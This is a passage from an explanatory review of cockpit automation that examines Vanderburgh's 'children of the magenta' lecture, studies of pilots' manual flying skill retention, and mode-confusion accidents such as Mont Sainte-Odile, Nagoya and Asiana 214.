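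The rule has limits. A pilot who selects a heading on the panel still needs to know where the aircraft is. At Cali, a heading straight back to the centreline would also have led into the mountains. Stepping down might have freed one pilot to study the chart, but the crew would still have had to stop descending until they knew their position. Some approaches cannot be flown without the FMS. Deener also points out that a higher level is sometimes the right choice. A private pilot with little instrument training who strays into cloud may do better to engage the autopilot than to fly by hand.

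Pilots also disagree about what the lowest level includes. One pilot objected in a comment on Bone's article that the lowest level should mean raw data, because hand flying with the flight director on gives little practice at scanning the instruments.

### The 68 per cent figure

According to Bone, Vanderburgh's group analysed accidents, incidents and violations and concluded that automation mismanagement had caused 68 per cent of them. Bone cites no published version of this internal airline review, and none appears to be in circulation, so outsiders cannot check how many events the group analysed, how it chose them or what it counted as mismanagement.

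The figure has also changed with repetition. *Children of the Magenta* (2024), a web note on AI-written software, quotes a social media thread by Dave Anderson in which automation dependency was "a significant factor in 68% of airline accidents". This version leaves out the incidents and violations, which may have been most of the sample, and turns one airline's review into a statistic about the whole industry.

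Even if the original figure is right, it is weak evidence about whether automation made flying more dangerous. Many errors will involve automation on a fleet where it does most of the flying. Automation's share of accidents would also have risen if it had prevented many accidents of other kinds. The figure gave American a good reason to change its training, but it doesn't measure how often pilots mismanage automation or how often that leads to a crash.

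### The manoeuvring course and American 587

Vanderburgh also taught the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program (AAMP), American's course on recovering an aircraft from dangerous attitudes. The course came under scrutiny after American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, crashed into a residential area of New York on 12 November 2001. The plane's vertical stabilizer, the tail fin that carries the rudder, had broken off in flight.

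The aircraft had twice flown through the wake of a Boeing 747 ahead of it. The second time, the first officer made a series of large movements with the control wheel and rudder pedals. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) traced the loss of the fin to those movements, which put more load on it than its design could bear. The NTSB called the rudder inputs "unnecessary and excessive" and named the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of the AAMP as contributing factors.

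The NTSB found that the AAMP's ground school had encouraged pilots to use the rudder when recovering from an upset. It also found that the program exaggerated the effects of wake turbulence on large aircraft, as Claims Journal (2004) reported. The turbulence that Flight 587 encountered did not threaten its stability.

The first officer had taken the course in March 1997, according to Plane & Pilot. A captain told investigators that the first officer had been "very aggressive" on the rudder pedals after meeting wake turbulence in a Boeing 727 some time that year. The captain could not date the flight more closely, so it may have come before or after the course, and it does not show whether the first officer learned the habit there.

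Before the final report, Airbus accused the AAMP of encouraging dangerously heavy use of the rudder. FlightGlobal's *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident* contrasted this with another analysis, which pointed to the aircraft's sensitive rudder controls. At 250 knots, a pilot could get full rudder by moving the pedals about an inch and a quarter. An American official testified that he did not think any pilot would have expected that.

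The board members disagreed about how much weight to give the training. The staff draft had listed the AAMP before the rudder design, but the board voted to reverse the order, with two members against, according to the NTSB's letter of recommendations. One of the two, Carol Carmody, objected that the change downplayed the course's effect on the pilot's actions, in a dissent quoted in FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*.

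Vanderburgh's defenders have mostly answered in comments and blog posts. A pilot who taught the AAMP with him replied to Bone's article that the classes were meant to keep pilots proficient at manual flying and able to judge which level of automation served them best. He praised Vanderburgh's dedication to safety but did not discuss the rudder. Another reader, who had watched the videos many times, called the course a scapegoat and recalled Vanderburgh telling pilots to use "some rudder, not a ton". In *Case Study American Airlines 587*, Albright calls the AAMP excellent but compares it to a doctoral course that pilots without a firm grasp of the basics could easily misunderstand.

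The course could still be at fault despite the quotation, because a pilot told to use "some rudder" could easily use all of it on an aircraft that gives full rudder for an inch and a quarter of pedal. The finding shows that training pilots to take over by hand can introduce new errors, particularly when a simulator or an instructor gives a false impression of how the aircraft will respond. It does not count against Vanderburgh's advice on automation, which was a separate subject.

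### How people use the phrase now

Pilots outside American Airlines have watched the lecture for years. One remembers seeing it in ground school for the Embraer 175, a regional jet. American once had a copy removed from YouTube on copyright grounds, which annoyed pilots who thought everyone should see it, but other copies are now online.

Many people use the phrase to mean something different from what the lecture meant. *Magenta line* describes it as shorthand for pilots who can manage systems but lack the skill to fly with authority, and says it is sometimes used as an insult in arguments about "real pilots" and "kids these days". *The Autopilot Paradox* (2025), a blog post on industrial safety, says Vanderburgh noticed "a disturbing trend among young pilots". *Are We Becoming Children of the MagentAI?* (2025) says pilots were forgetting how to fly and presents this as a warning to people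 who use AI tools. Schwab (2026), in *Children of the Magenta Line*, makes a similar comparison with programmers and says that some pilots followed the line into a mountain.

Vanderburgh blamed the airline's training rather than young pilots. He said of the co-pilot in his runway example, "We created him." The captain at Cali was 57 and had flown Air Force fighters, and the first officer had once been an Air Force Instructor of the Year. One pilot who commented on Bone's article thought that today's experienced captains were the real children of the magenta, since they were the ones flying when Vanderburgh spoke. This pilot added that new first officers are comfortable with the FMS but lack basic handling skills, which is closer to the popular complaint.

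The popular version has some basis in the lecture. According to *Automation Dependency Review* (2014), a pilot's blog post, Vanderburgh also urged pilots to turn everything off from time to time to stay proficient. Choosing the right level of automation depends on being able to fly at that level, which is a separate skill. One of Bone's readers, who had flown the 757, wrote that stepping down to a lower level can be frightening for a pilot who is already overloaded and out of practice at hand flying. Such a pilot may know Vanderburgh's rule but keep typing instead of stepping down.

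## Do pilots who rely on automation lose the ability to fly by hand?

In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked how quickly manual skills decline without use. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already answered part of that question in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971). They trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested everyone again after four months without practice. Both groups could still control the aircraft, and although their accuracy had slipped on some measures, it never slipped by enough to matter in flight. Both groups did worse on procedures, the separate steps a pilot has to carry out in order, and that loss was large enough to matter.

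Later researchers have kept this distinction. Hand-eye skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls accurately. Cognitive flying skills include knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and which instrument has failed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) points out that US rules on how recently a pilot must have flown roughly match the 1971 result. A pilot who flies by looking outside, with no passengers, can go almost two years without flying, but one who flies by instruments, which takes more thought, can go only six months.

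Hand-eye skills do fade eventually. A review of research on skill retention by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 male students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The researchers retested them after gaps of one day to two years. The eight-hour group generally stayed on target for longer, but after two years it did no better than the one-hour group. Four months may be too short a gap to show much loss.

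Neither experiment is much like an airline pilot's career. Working airline pilots don't go months without flying. They usually take off and land by hand, and they are supposed to check the FMS against the chart while it steers, which could keep their cognitive skills in use. But the automation does most of their flying for decades.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots were paid volunteers who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours on the experiment. They flew around Memphis, where most had never been, in a simulator set up like their own airline's aircraft. Another 747 pilot sat in the second seat and did routine tasks on request, but offered no advice and did not mention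 anything going wrong.

To test hand-eye skills, the experimenters asked the pilots to follow a programmed route three ways: with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, and by hand on raw data. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or let the course deviation needle reach the end of its scale. To save time, the pilots flew only the arrival with the autopilot on. When flying by hand, they also flew an approach and a missed approach, the climb away from the runway when a crew cannot land.

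All 16 pilots had trained extensively on raw data early in their careers. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice while leaving the flight director on, but only two ever switched off both.

| Error | Autopilot on | By hand with flight director | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
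| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: localizer | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: glide slope | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | Not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | Not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | Not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

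The differences on the arrival were not statistically significant, though pilots missed more speeds there with the flight director and autothrottle on than they did on raw data. Casner and colleagues suspected that the cause was the way the autothrottle worked without the autopilot, or the pilots' understanding of it. If so, some of the errors pilots made while flying by hand had little to do with their hand-flying skill. Pilots made few errors on the approach, and those who strayed from the radio beams noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

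The missed approach was harder. Pilots missed 2 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and 12 of 32 on raw data. The odds ratio is

(12/20) ÷ (2/30) = 9.0

which means that the odds of missing a speed were nine times as high on raw data. A sentence in the article puts the higher rate in the flight director condition, but this appears to be a slip, because the counts in its table give 9.0 only with raw data as the worse condition. Each pilot contributed two assignments, so a few weak performers could account for a good part of the gap.

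Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but largely intact. That is fair for the arrival and the approach, but seems generous for the missed approach, where pilots on raw data missed more than a third of their speeds. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the errors could reflect lost skill or a busy manoeuvre that many pilots would always have found difficult.

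### Navigating without the FMS

The same pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the FMS. All of them had learned to do this and none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty. The problems came later:

- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart.
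- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and passed two miles or more to the east of the point where a missed approach should begin.
- Another three announced that point when they were at least three miles short of it or beyond it.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six did not fly the published heading after the missed approach.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. Casner and colleagues argued that the pilots were no longer rechecking the chart, working out where they were or deciding what had to happen next, which the FMS normally does most of for them. They didn't think the pilots had forgotten how to use the equipment, since nearly all of them could work the radios. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

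The test was harsher than a real flight, in which a second pilot would probably have spoken up about a missed descent. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an airline crew would get lost. They are a better guide to which skills are weak, because the pilots who made these errors still met all 32 speed assignments in the navigation test.

### Recognising a failed instrument

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. They then made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator, and blocked the air-pressure sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

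With one exception, every pilot remarked on every fault. Fewer compared the suspect instrument with others, even though working altimeters and heading indicators were within easy view. Eleven pilots checked another altimeter and ten checked another heading indicator. Twelve followed the false altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, including all five who had not checked another altimeter and seven of the 11 who had, so checking was often not enough, or came too late.

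In the airspeed failure, no instrument showed the correct speed, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stick shaker warned of a stall. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Eight pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, and the other eight had between four and 13.

Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggested that such training may cover a few familiar failures without teaching pilots to handle unfamiliar ones. Without a comparison group, the study also can't rule out that some of the pilots never had the skill. Three of the 16 did not report much training of this kind even at the start of their careers.

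### Wandering thoughts

Casner and colleagues theorized that cognitive skills fade in pilots who let their minds drift during the spare time automation gives them. Pilots who use that time to follow the flight keep rehearsing the thinking that navigation requires.

To test this, an experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated. With all the automation on, 20 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. This fell to 11.7 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 6.9 per cent when they flew by hand on raw data.

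Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56), and mind-wandering accounted statistically for about 30 per cent of the variation in those errors between pilots. In the airspeed failure, pilots whose minds wandered more over the whole session had more stall warnings (r = .76, or about 58 per cent of the variation). Mind-wandering did not correlate significantly with errors in hand-eye flying.

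These results fit the theory, but they don't show that mind-wandering erodes skill. A tired or bored pilot might both daydream and make mistakes. The theory is also about habits built over years, while the experimenters sampled thoughts on a single day. A pilot who was daydreaming during the navigation test may have missed a descent because of inattention at that moment, even if the underlying skill was intact. Momentary inattention explains the airspeed failure results less well, since the failure had every pilot's attention, but pilots who were less able or less interested to begin with could produce the same pattern.

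The sample of 16 pilots is also too small to estimate the correlations precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .09 to .83 for the correlation of .56, and from about .42 to .91 for the correlation of .76. A better test would teach some pilots to monitor actively, leave others alone and compare how well both groups navigate months later. Casner and colleagues called for research on active monitoring, but doubted whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

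### Pilots with more and less practice

Other researchers have compared pilots who differ in how much they fly by hand. In 1995 Veillette tested airline pilots in a simulator, some used to automated flight decks and others to conventional ones. They had not volunteered, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to sign up for a test of their flying. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots from automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path. Its summary of Veillette's study does not give the size of the difference, and a statistically significant difference can still be too small to affect safety.

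In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence, and they rated their own skills higher than their flying justified. Gillen did not test the same pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so the study does not show whether their skills had declined. In a 1998 Australian survey, cited in an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, 43 per cent of pilots said their manual flying had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft. If these pilots overrated themselves, as those in Gillen's study did, the true figure could be higher.

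*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) begins with an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England in fairly good weather. The pilots decided to fly the approach by hand with the flight director on, but forgot to select its approach mode, so the guidance bars did not show them when to descend. When they noticed that they were slightly high, they switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. They had been managing until then, but without the guidance bars the aircraft wandered about the approach path and lost too much speed, and its tail hit the runway on landing. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate.

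For the main experiment, Ebbatson had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly a demanding approach in a Boeing 737-300 simulator, with one engine failed and a shifting crosswind. An examiner rated a significant proportion of them as poor. How well they flew depended on how much they had flown by hand recently, rather than over the years. Ebbatson, Harris and two colleagues published this result in a journal in 2010. Recent practice particularly affected control of airspeed, which was also what Casner's pilots had most trouble with when flying by hand.

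Speed control may be vulnerable because it takes thought as well as manual skill. Experienced pilots told Ebbatson that they rely on a refined mental model of the aircraft, which lets them predict its response with little effort. A pilot who knows roughly what pitch and thrust will give 180 knots can set them and make small corrections, while one who has forgotten has to watch the airspeed and keep reacting to it, as Bainbridge had predicted for plant operators who were out of practice. If so, hand-eye and cognitive skills are less separate than the 1971 experiment suggested.

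### Long-haul and short-haul crews

Ebbatson suggested repeating the experiment with long-haul pilots, who might land an aircraft only two or three times a month. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in Munich and Berlin did something similar with a major European airline, comparing 27 captains of long-haul Airbus A340s with 30 first officers of short-haul A320s. The airline rostered the pilots for the test as part of their duties, so none were volunteers except two who replaced captains who were ill.

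Each pilot flew a 45-minute scenario at night, in a simulator of the type they normally flew. After a missed approach at Munich, the experimenters disabled the autopilot and flight director, and the pilot had to land on raw data. The licensing standard allows a deviation of up to one dot on the localizer and glide slope scales. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded it at some point, compared with two of the 30 first officers. There were only nine failures, and if both groups were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the captains would still occur by chance about one time in 20.

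The average deviations are stronger evidence. The captains' deviations were about two and a half times the first officers' on the localizer and more than twice theirs on the glide slope. The effect sizes were r = .73 and .74, and researchers usually call anything above .5 large.

Haslbeck and colleagues chose groups as different as possible, which makes the cause of the difference in performance hard to identify. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous month, and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier and were flying an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Some of the difference may also have come from recent training, because the captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated on operational decisions, while the first officers had reportedly been practising manual flying.

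A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), analysed raw data approaches by 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice predicted it better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The short-haul captains had made about 17 landings in the past month, while the long-haul first officers had made two or three. The captains were also, on average, nearly seven years older and six years further from flight school, so they should have flown worse if age or time since training were the main cause.

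*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) examined how the same 126 pilots moved the sidestick. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, long-haul pilots were about twice as far from the centre of both beams as short-haul pilots. They also made larger stick movements and more often moved the stick in two directions at once, which instructors advise against on these aircraft. Flying short-haul or long-haul accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the size of roll inputs after allowing for other factors, and rank accounted for 4 per cent.

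Because the long-haul pilots all flew A340s and the short-haul pilots all flew A320s, these comparisons can't fully separate differences between the pilots from differences between the aircraft. Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that the A340's greater inertia might even help in gusty wind, but concede that the aircraft may explain part of the difference in stick movements. Testing both groups in the same simulator would help separate the two effects, although one group would be flying an unfamiliar aircraft.

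The subtitle of *Flying the Needles* attributes the erosion of pilots' skills to flight deck automation, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. The A320 and the A340 are both highly automated, yet the short-haul pilots flew accurately. The long-haul pilots made few landings, and would make few even without an autopilot, because their flights are long and several pilots share them. Automation does take away practice they might otherwise get between landings, but 16 or 17 landings a month seem to be enough to maintain this skill.

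Casner found that long-haul 747 pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, and much of the apparent conflict with these results comes from how the studies measured errors. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale. On raw data, that happened to one pilot on the localizer and two on the glide slope. The German researchers measured every small deviation and applied a stricter limit. Pilots who are short of practice probably fly less precisely but usually stay within the bounds that matter, though a minority exceed them.

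### How fast does the skill fade?

Measuring how fast a skill fades requires people to stop practising it, and working pilots cannot stop flying for six months. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, therefore taught 38 people, nearly all of them students at Delft University of Technology, a task they had never done. Participants used a sidestick to keep the pitch and roll of a simulated airliner on target. The aircraft behaved like one about the size of a Boeing 757 close to a stall at 41,000 feet, which made it hard to control. Everyone flew 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. The researchers then split them into three matched groups, whose first retests came after two, three and six months.

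At the end of training, the average error was about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 in roll. By the first retest it had risen by 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 in roll, or roughly 5 and 13 per cent of the improvement from training. The students had mastered pitch control sooner than roll control, so they had practised it for longer after mastering it, and they forgot less of it.

The group that waited six months did about as well at its first retest as the group that waited two. This suggests that people lose some skill in the first couple of months and then level off, whereas Wijlens and colleagues had expected little loss at first and faster loss later. But each group had only 12 or 13 members, so they could have missed a real difference between two and six months. They recommended at least twice as many people per group.

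The students regained the skill quickly. After two months, five runs, or seven and a half minutes of flying, returned them to their earlier standard. After three months, five runs were not quite enough. This agrees with the informal reports from the early 1980s that co-pilots recovered their manual flying skills with some practice before changing aircraft. The Delft task involved no navigation, radio calls or decisions, so it did not test how fast cognitive skills return.

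Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to turn this kind of research into a training schedule. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, uses the formula for exponential decay:

R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt)

R(0) is the pilot's skill at the start, R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ sets how fast it fades. The pilot loses the same fraction of the remaining skill every month. Leonidov says that Casner and colleagues found a decline of about 30 per cent in cognitive skills over four months. In that case 70 per cent is left after four months, and

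λ = −ln(0.7) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.089 per month

If an airline wants its pilots to keep at least 80 per cent of their skill, the longest gap it can allow between training sessions is

t = ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 0.089 ≈ 2.5 months

In the calculation, Leonidov switches to a loss of 50 per cent in four months, which gives a λ of about 0.17 and a maximum gap of 1.3 months between sessions. Leonidov then recommends a simulator session every three months, by which time cognitive skills would have fallen to 59 per cent on the same figures. Leonidov accepts that training every month or so may be impractical and hopes that classroom exercises and hand flying on ordinary flights will make up the difference. The article's table of alternative decay rates makes the three-month schedule look safer than it is, because the recommended gaps in the table are about twice as long as the formula gives for an 80 per cent threshold.

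The larger problem is that Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not have measured a 30 per cent decline over any period. The 30 per cent in their article is the share of the variation in navigation errors that was associated with wandering thoughts (the square of the correlation, .56). The four months come from the 1971 experiment, which they describe in their introduction. Leonidov's starting point appears to combine the two figures.

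The shape of the curve is also doubtful. Leonidov assumes that hand-eye skills fade at a λ of 0.05, so pilots lose 10 per cent after two months and 26 per cent after six. Wijlens and colleagues found no such widening gap between their groups. A formula in which skill falls to a lower level and stays there would fit their results better. It is also unclear what it would mean for a pilot to have 80 per cent of the ability to notice a missed descent. Leonidov acknowledges that nobody has tested the training programme and that the decay rates are average estimates. Regular practice may still be a good idea, but airlines cannot use the formula to decide how often to schedule it until someone measures λ in pilots.

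### Would younger pilots do as well?

Almost all of this research compares different pilots at a single point in time. Few studies retest the same pilots, which would show much more directly whether their skills decline. One FAA-sponsored study tested the same private pilots in flight 8, 16 and 24 months after they qualified. They were relatively inexperienced and did not fly airliners, so the results are a poor guide to how an airline captain's skills change over 20 years.

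Casner's pilots were also volunteers. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues warn that fairly skilled pilots tend to volunteer for experiments like this. If so, a random sample of 747 pilots might have flown worse by hand.

How well pilots keep their hand-flying skills also depends on their early experience. The pilots in Casner's study had spent 27 per cent of their flying time in aircraft without an FMS, or about 4,800 hours for the average pilot. Casner and colleagues stress that hand-eye skills last if pilots learn them well at the start, and that their findings may no longer hold if airlines and flight schools cut back on training in basic handling or instrument scanning. A first officer who has flown little except automated jets may have less skill to retain.

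The Munich results are mildly reassuring on this point. The short-haul first officers in the 126-pilot study were 30 years old on average and about six years out of flight school. They had done 70 per cent of their flying on the highly automated A320, and they were in the fleet that flew the raw data approach more accurately. They all worked for one airline, which had trained them well enough and gave them plenty of landings. But the study tested only how precisely they could follow two radio beams, not whether they could navigate without the FMS or work out which instrument had failed, the tasks on which Casner's much more experienced pilots did worst.

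## How do pilots come to misunderstand what the automation is doing?

Hand-flying skill does not help pilots who wrongly believe the autopilot is holding their altitude, as the crew of Eastern Flight 401 did. Researchers call this mode confusion, which means that a pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, or expects a mode to do something it does not.

Confusion can start when a pilot selects the wrong mode or enters a number meant for a different one. It can also start when the automation changes mode on its own, or when the pilot knows which mode is active but is wrong about how it behaves. Accidents rarely involve only one of these problems, because a crew that misses a mode change often also misunderstands the new mode.

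### Automation surprises

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who worked together at Ohio State University, studied the problem through the 1990s. They surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300, and later of the Airbus A320, about times when the automation had surprised them. In an experiment published in 1994, 20 pilots flew a 737 simulator through tasks chosen to reveal how well they understood the FMS. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not knowing how the system worked.

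Woods and Sarter (1998) drew these studies together in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They use "automation surprise" to mean that the automation does something the crew did not expect, or does not do something they did expect. The misunderstanding behind it may have begun minutes earlier. Crews generally discovered it from the flight path rather than their displays, when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. This could leave little time to recover.

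Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediate instruction from the pilots, the pilots had gaps in their knowledge of it, and the displays gave them little sign of what it was doing. Every change of mode appears on the mode display, in front of both pilots, but Woods and Sarter blamed missed changes on the display, which they considered crude, rather than on carelessness. They doubted that telling pilots to watch it more closely or call out its changes would help much. They were probably too pessimistic, given the trials in which callouts improved crews' awareness. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that would show pilots what the automation was about to do. The cockpit map already did this for the route, but nothing comparable existed for climbs and descents.

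Training also left gaps. Airlines taught a basic set of modes, not always the same set, and expected pilots to learn the rest in service. In 1996, Learmount reported in *Flight International* that NASA had observed that pilots needed about a year on the job to become effective in an automated cockpit. In a 2012 study, 60 per cent of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, cited the study at a safety conference covered in Rosenkrans's *Lasting Impact* (2015).

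This research explains how mode confusion arises much better than how dangerous it is. People who answer a survey about surprises remember the surprising flights, and the experimenters chose simulator tasks that would expose weaknesses. Woods and Sarter themselves said that most of these errors had no significant consequences in service, because pilots' expertise usually made up for the awkward design. Incident counts don't settle the matter either, since Learmount reported that 60 per cent of altitude deviations in NASA's voluntary reporting system involved aircraft with electronic "glass" cockpits, but did not say what share of flights those aircraft made.

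Woods and Sarter also objected to the usual argument over whether the pilot or the machine was to blame. They pointed out that a mode error requires both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

### Two meanings of "33"

On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, for example, pilots used the same knob and the same small window on the panel to set the autopilot's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. A separate switch changed the mode.

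On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. A commission of investigation set out its findings in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The crew had accepted radar guidance to shorten their approach, but it did not line them up with the final track. They began descending at the right distance from the beacon but about ten degrees to the left of that track, according to the English text of the findings hosted by the FAA (2022). The descent settled at 3,300 feet a minute, when it should have been about 800.

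From the crew's conversation on the cockpit recording, the investigators concluded that the pilots had intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The rate of descent for a given angle is

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,190 feet a minute, so an angle of 3.3 degrees gives

15,190 × 0.0577 ≈ 880 feet a minute

The commission's figure of 800 feet a minute corresponds to a slightly slower approach, at just under 140 knots. If the panel was in vertical speed mode, though, entering the same digits would have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which at 150 knots is an angle of about 12 degrees.

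The mountains were in cloud. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the aircraft struck the ridge at 2,620 feet, about three miles after the point where it should have begun descending from 5,000 feet. On the intended path, it would have been at roughly 3,950 feet. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, and one might have alerted the crew.

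This explanation is the most likely but remains unproven. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary of the accident, says only that the pilots may have inadvertently selected vertical speed mode, and that this was never conclusively established. RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, reached the same view in *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, noting that the commission had worked through all the possible scenarios without a definitive answer. Much of the later debate was about the switch between the two modes.

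The pilots may have selected the wrong mode or failed to change one selected earlier. Either way, better hand flying would not have shown them the mistake. They could have caught it by comparing the rate of descent with the one they expected, but that took attention they also needed for getting back to the approach track. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed in full, so that 3,300 feet a minute no longer looked like 3.3 degrees. A pilot could still select the wrong mode, but the mistake would be easier to notice.

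### Changes that nobody asked for

Sometimes pilots select the right mode and the automation then switches to another. Woods and Sarter called these switches indirect mode changes. They depend on the automation's own logic, the conditions it senses and what the pilots have already entered. Many are routine, such as the change to altitude capture that had surprised Curry's 767 pilots.

A safety bulletin circulated by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, describes a less obvious case on the Boeing 777. The flight director normally starts in take-off mode when the crew switch it on before departure. If the altitude selected on the panel is within 20 feet of the altimeter reading, the flight director can change to altitude hold, and the guidance bars will then not direct the pilot into the proper climb. In the events behind the bulletin, crews took off without noticing the change, then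 restored the guidance in the air by pressing the take-off switch.

On 26 April 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, knew that the mode had changed but could not get out of it. The first officer, who was flying the approach by hand, accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to start a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off at about 1,000 feet. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode.

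According to the 1996 report by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the pilots then engaged the autopilot while go-around mode was still active, so the autopilot commanded a climb. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to get back down to the glide slope. A hard enough push disconnects the autopilot on some aircraft, but not on this one in go-around mode.

The pilot's wheel moved the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot could trim the aircraft by moving the tailplane itself, which has much more effect than the elevators. As the first officer pushed the wheel forward to lower the nose, the autopilot steadily trimmed the tailplane to raise it, almost to the limit. For a while these inputs roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending and the crew mainly noticed that the wheel was very heavy.

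The crew then disconnected the autopilot, but the tailplane stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, a protection system applied full thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, could not hold the nose down and decided to go around after all. The aircraft pitched up to more than 50 degrees, stalled and fell beside the runway. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

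The first officer had caused the mode change by accident. The more serious misunderstanding was about how the autopilot would respond when a pilot pushed against it. Pushing the wheel forward is a natural way to lower the nose, but here it made the aircraft steadily more dangerous. Letting go for a moment would have revealed the problem, but few pilots would let go so close to the ground.

Crews had fought the autopilot in this way before without crashing. In 1993 Airbus had offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode. Airbus recommended the modification but did not require it, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Training might have saved the crew, who had several chances to disconnect the autopilot and retrim, but with the modification they would not have needed to know about this exception.

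### Asiana 214: high and fast

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit the seawall at the end of a San Francisco runway on 6 July 2013. The day was clear, the winds were light, and nothing was wrong with the aircraft. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traced the plane's loss of speed on approach to an autothrottle that the pilots thought was controlling airspeed.

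The captain flying had come from the A320 and was training on the 777. He had 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 were on the 777 in airline service, according to Lacagnina (2014) in *Mismanaged Descent*. The captain monitoring him had more than 3,200 hours on the 777 and was on his first flight as an instructor. A first officer sat behind them as an observer.

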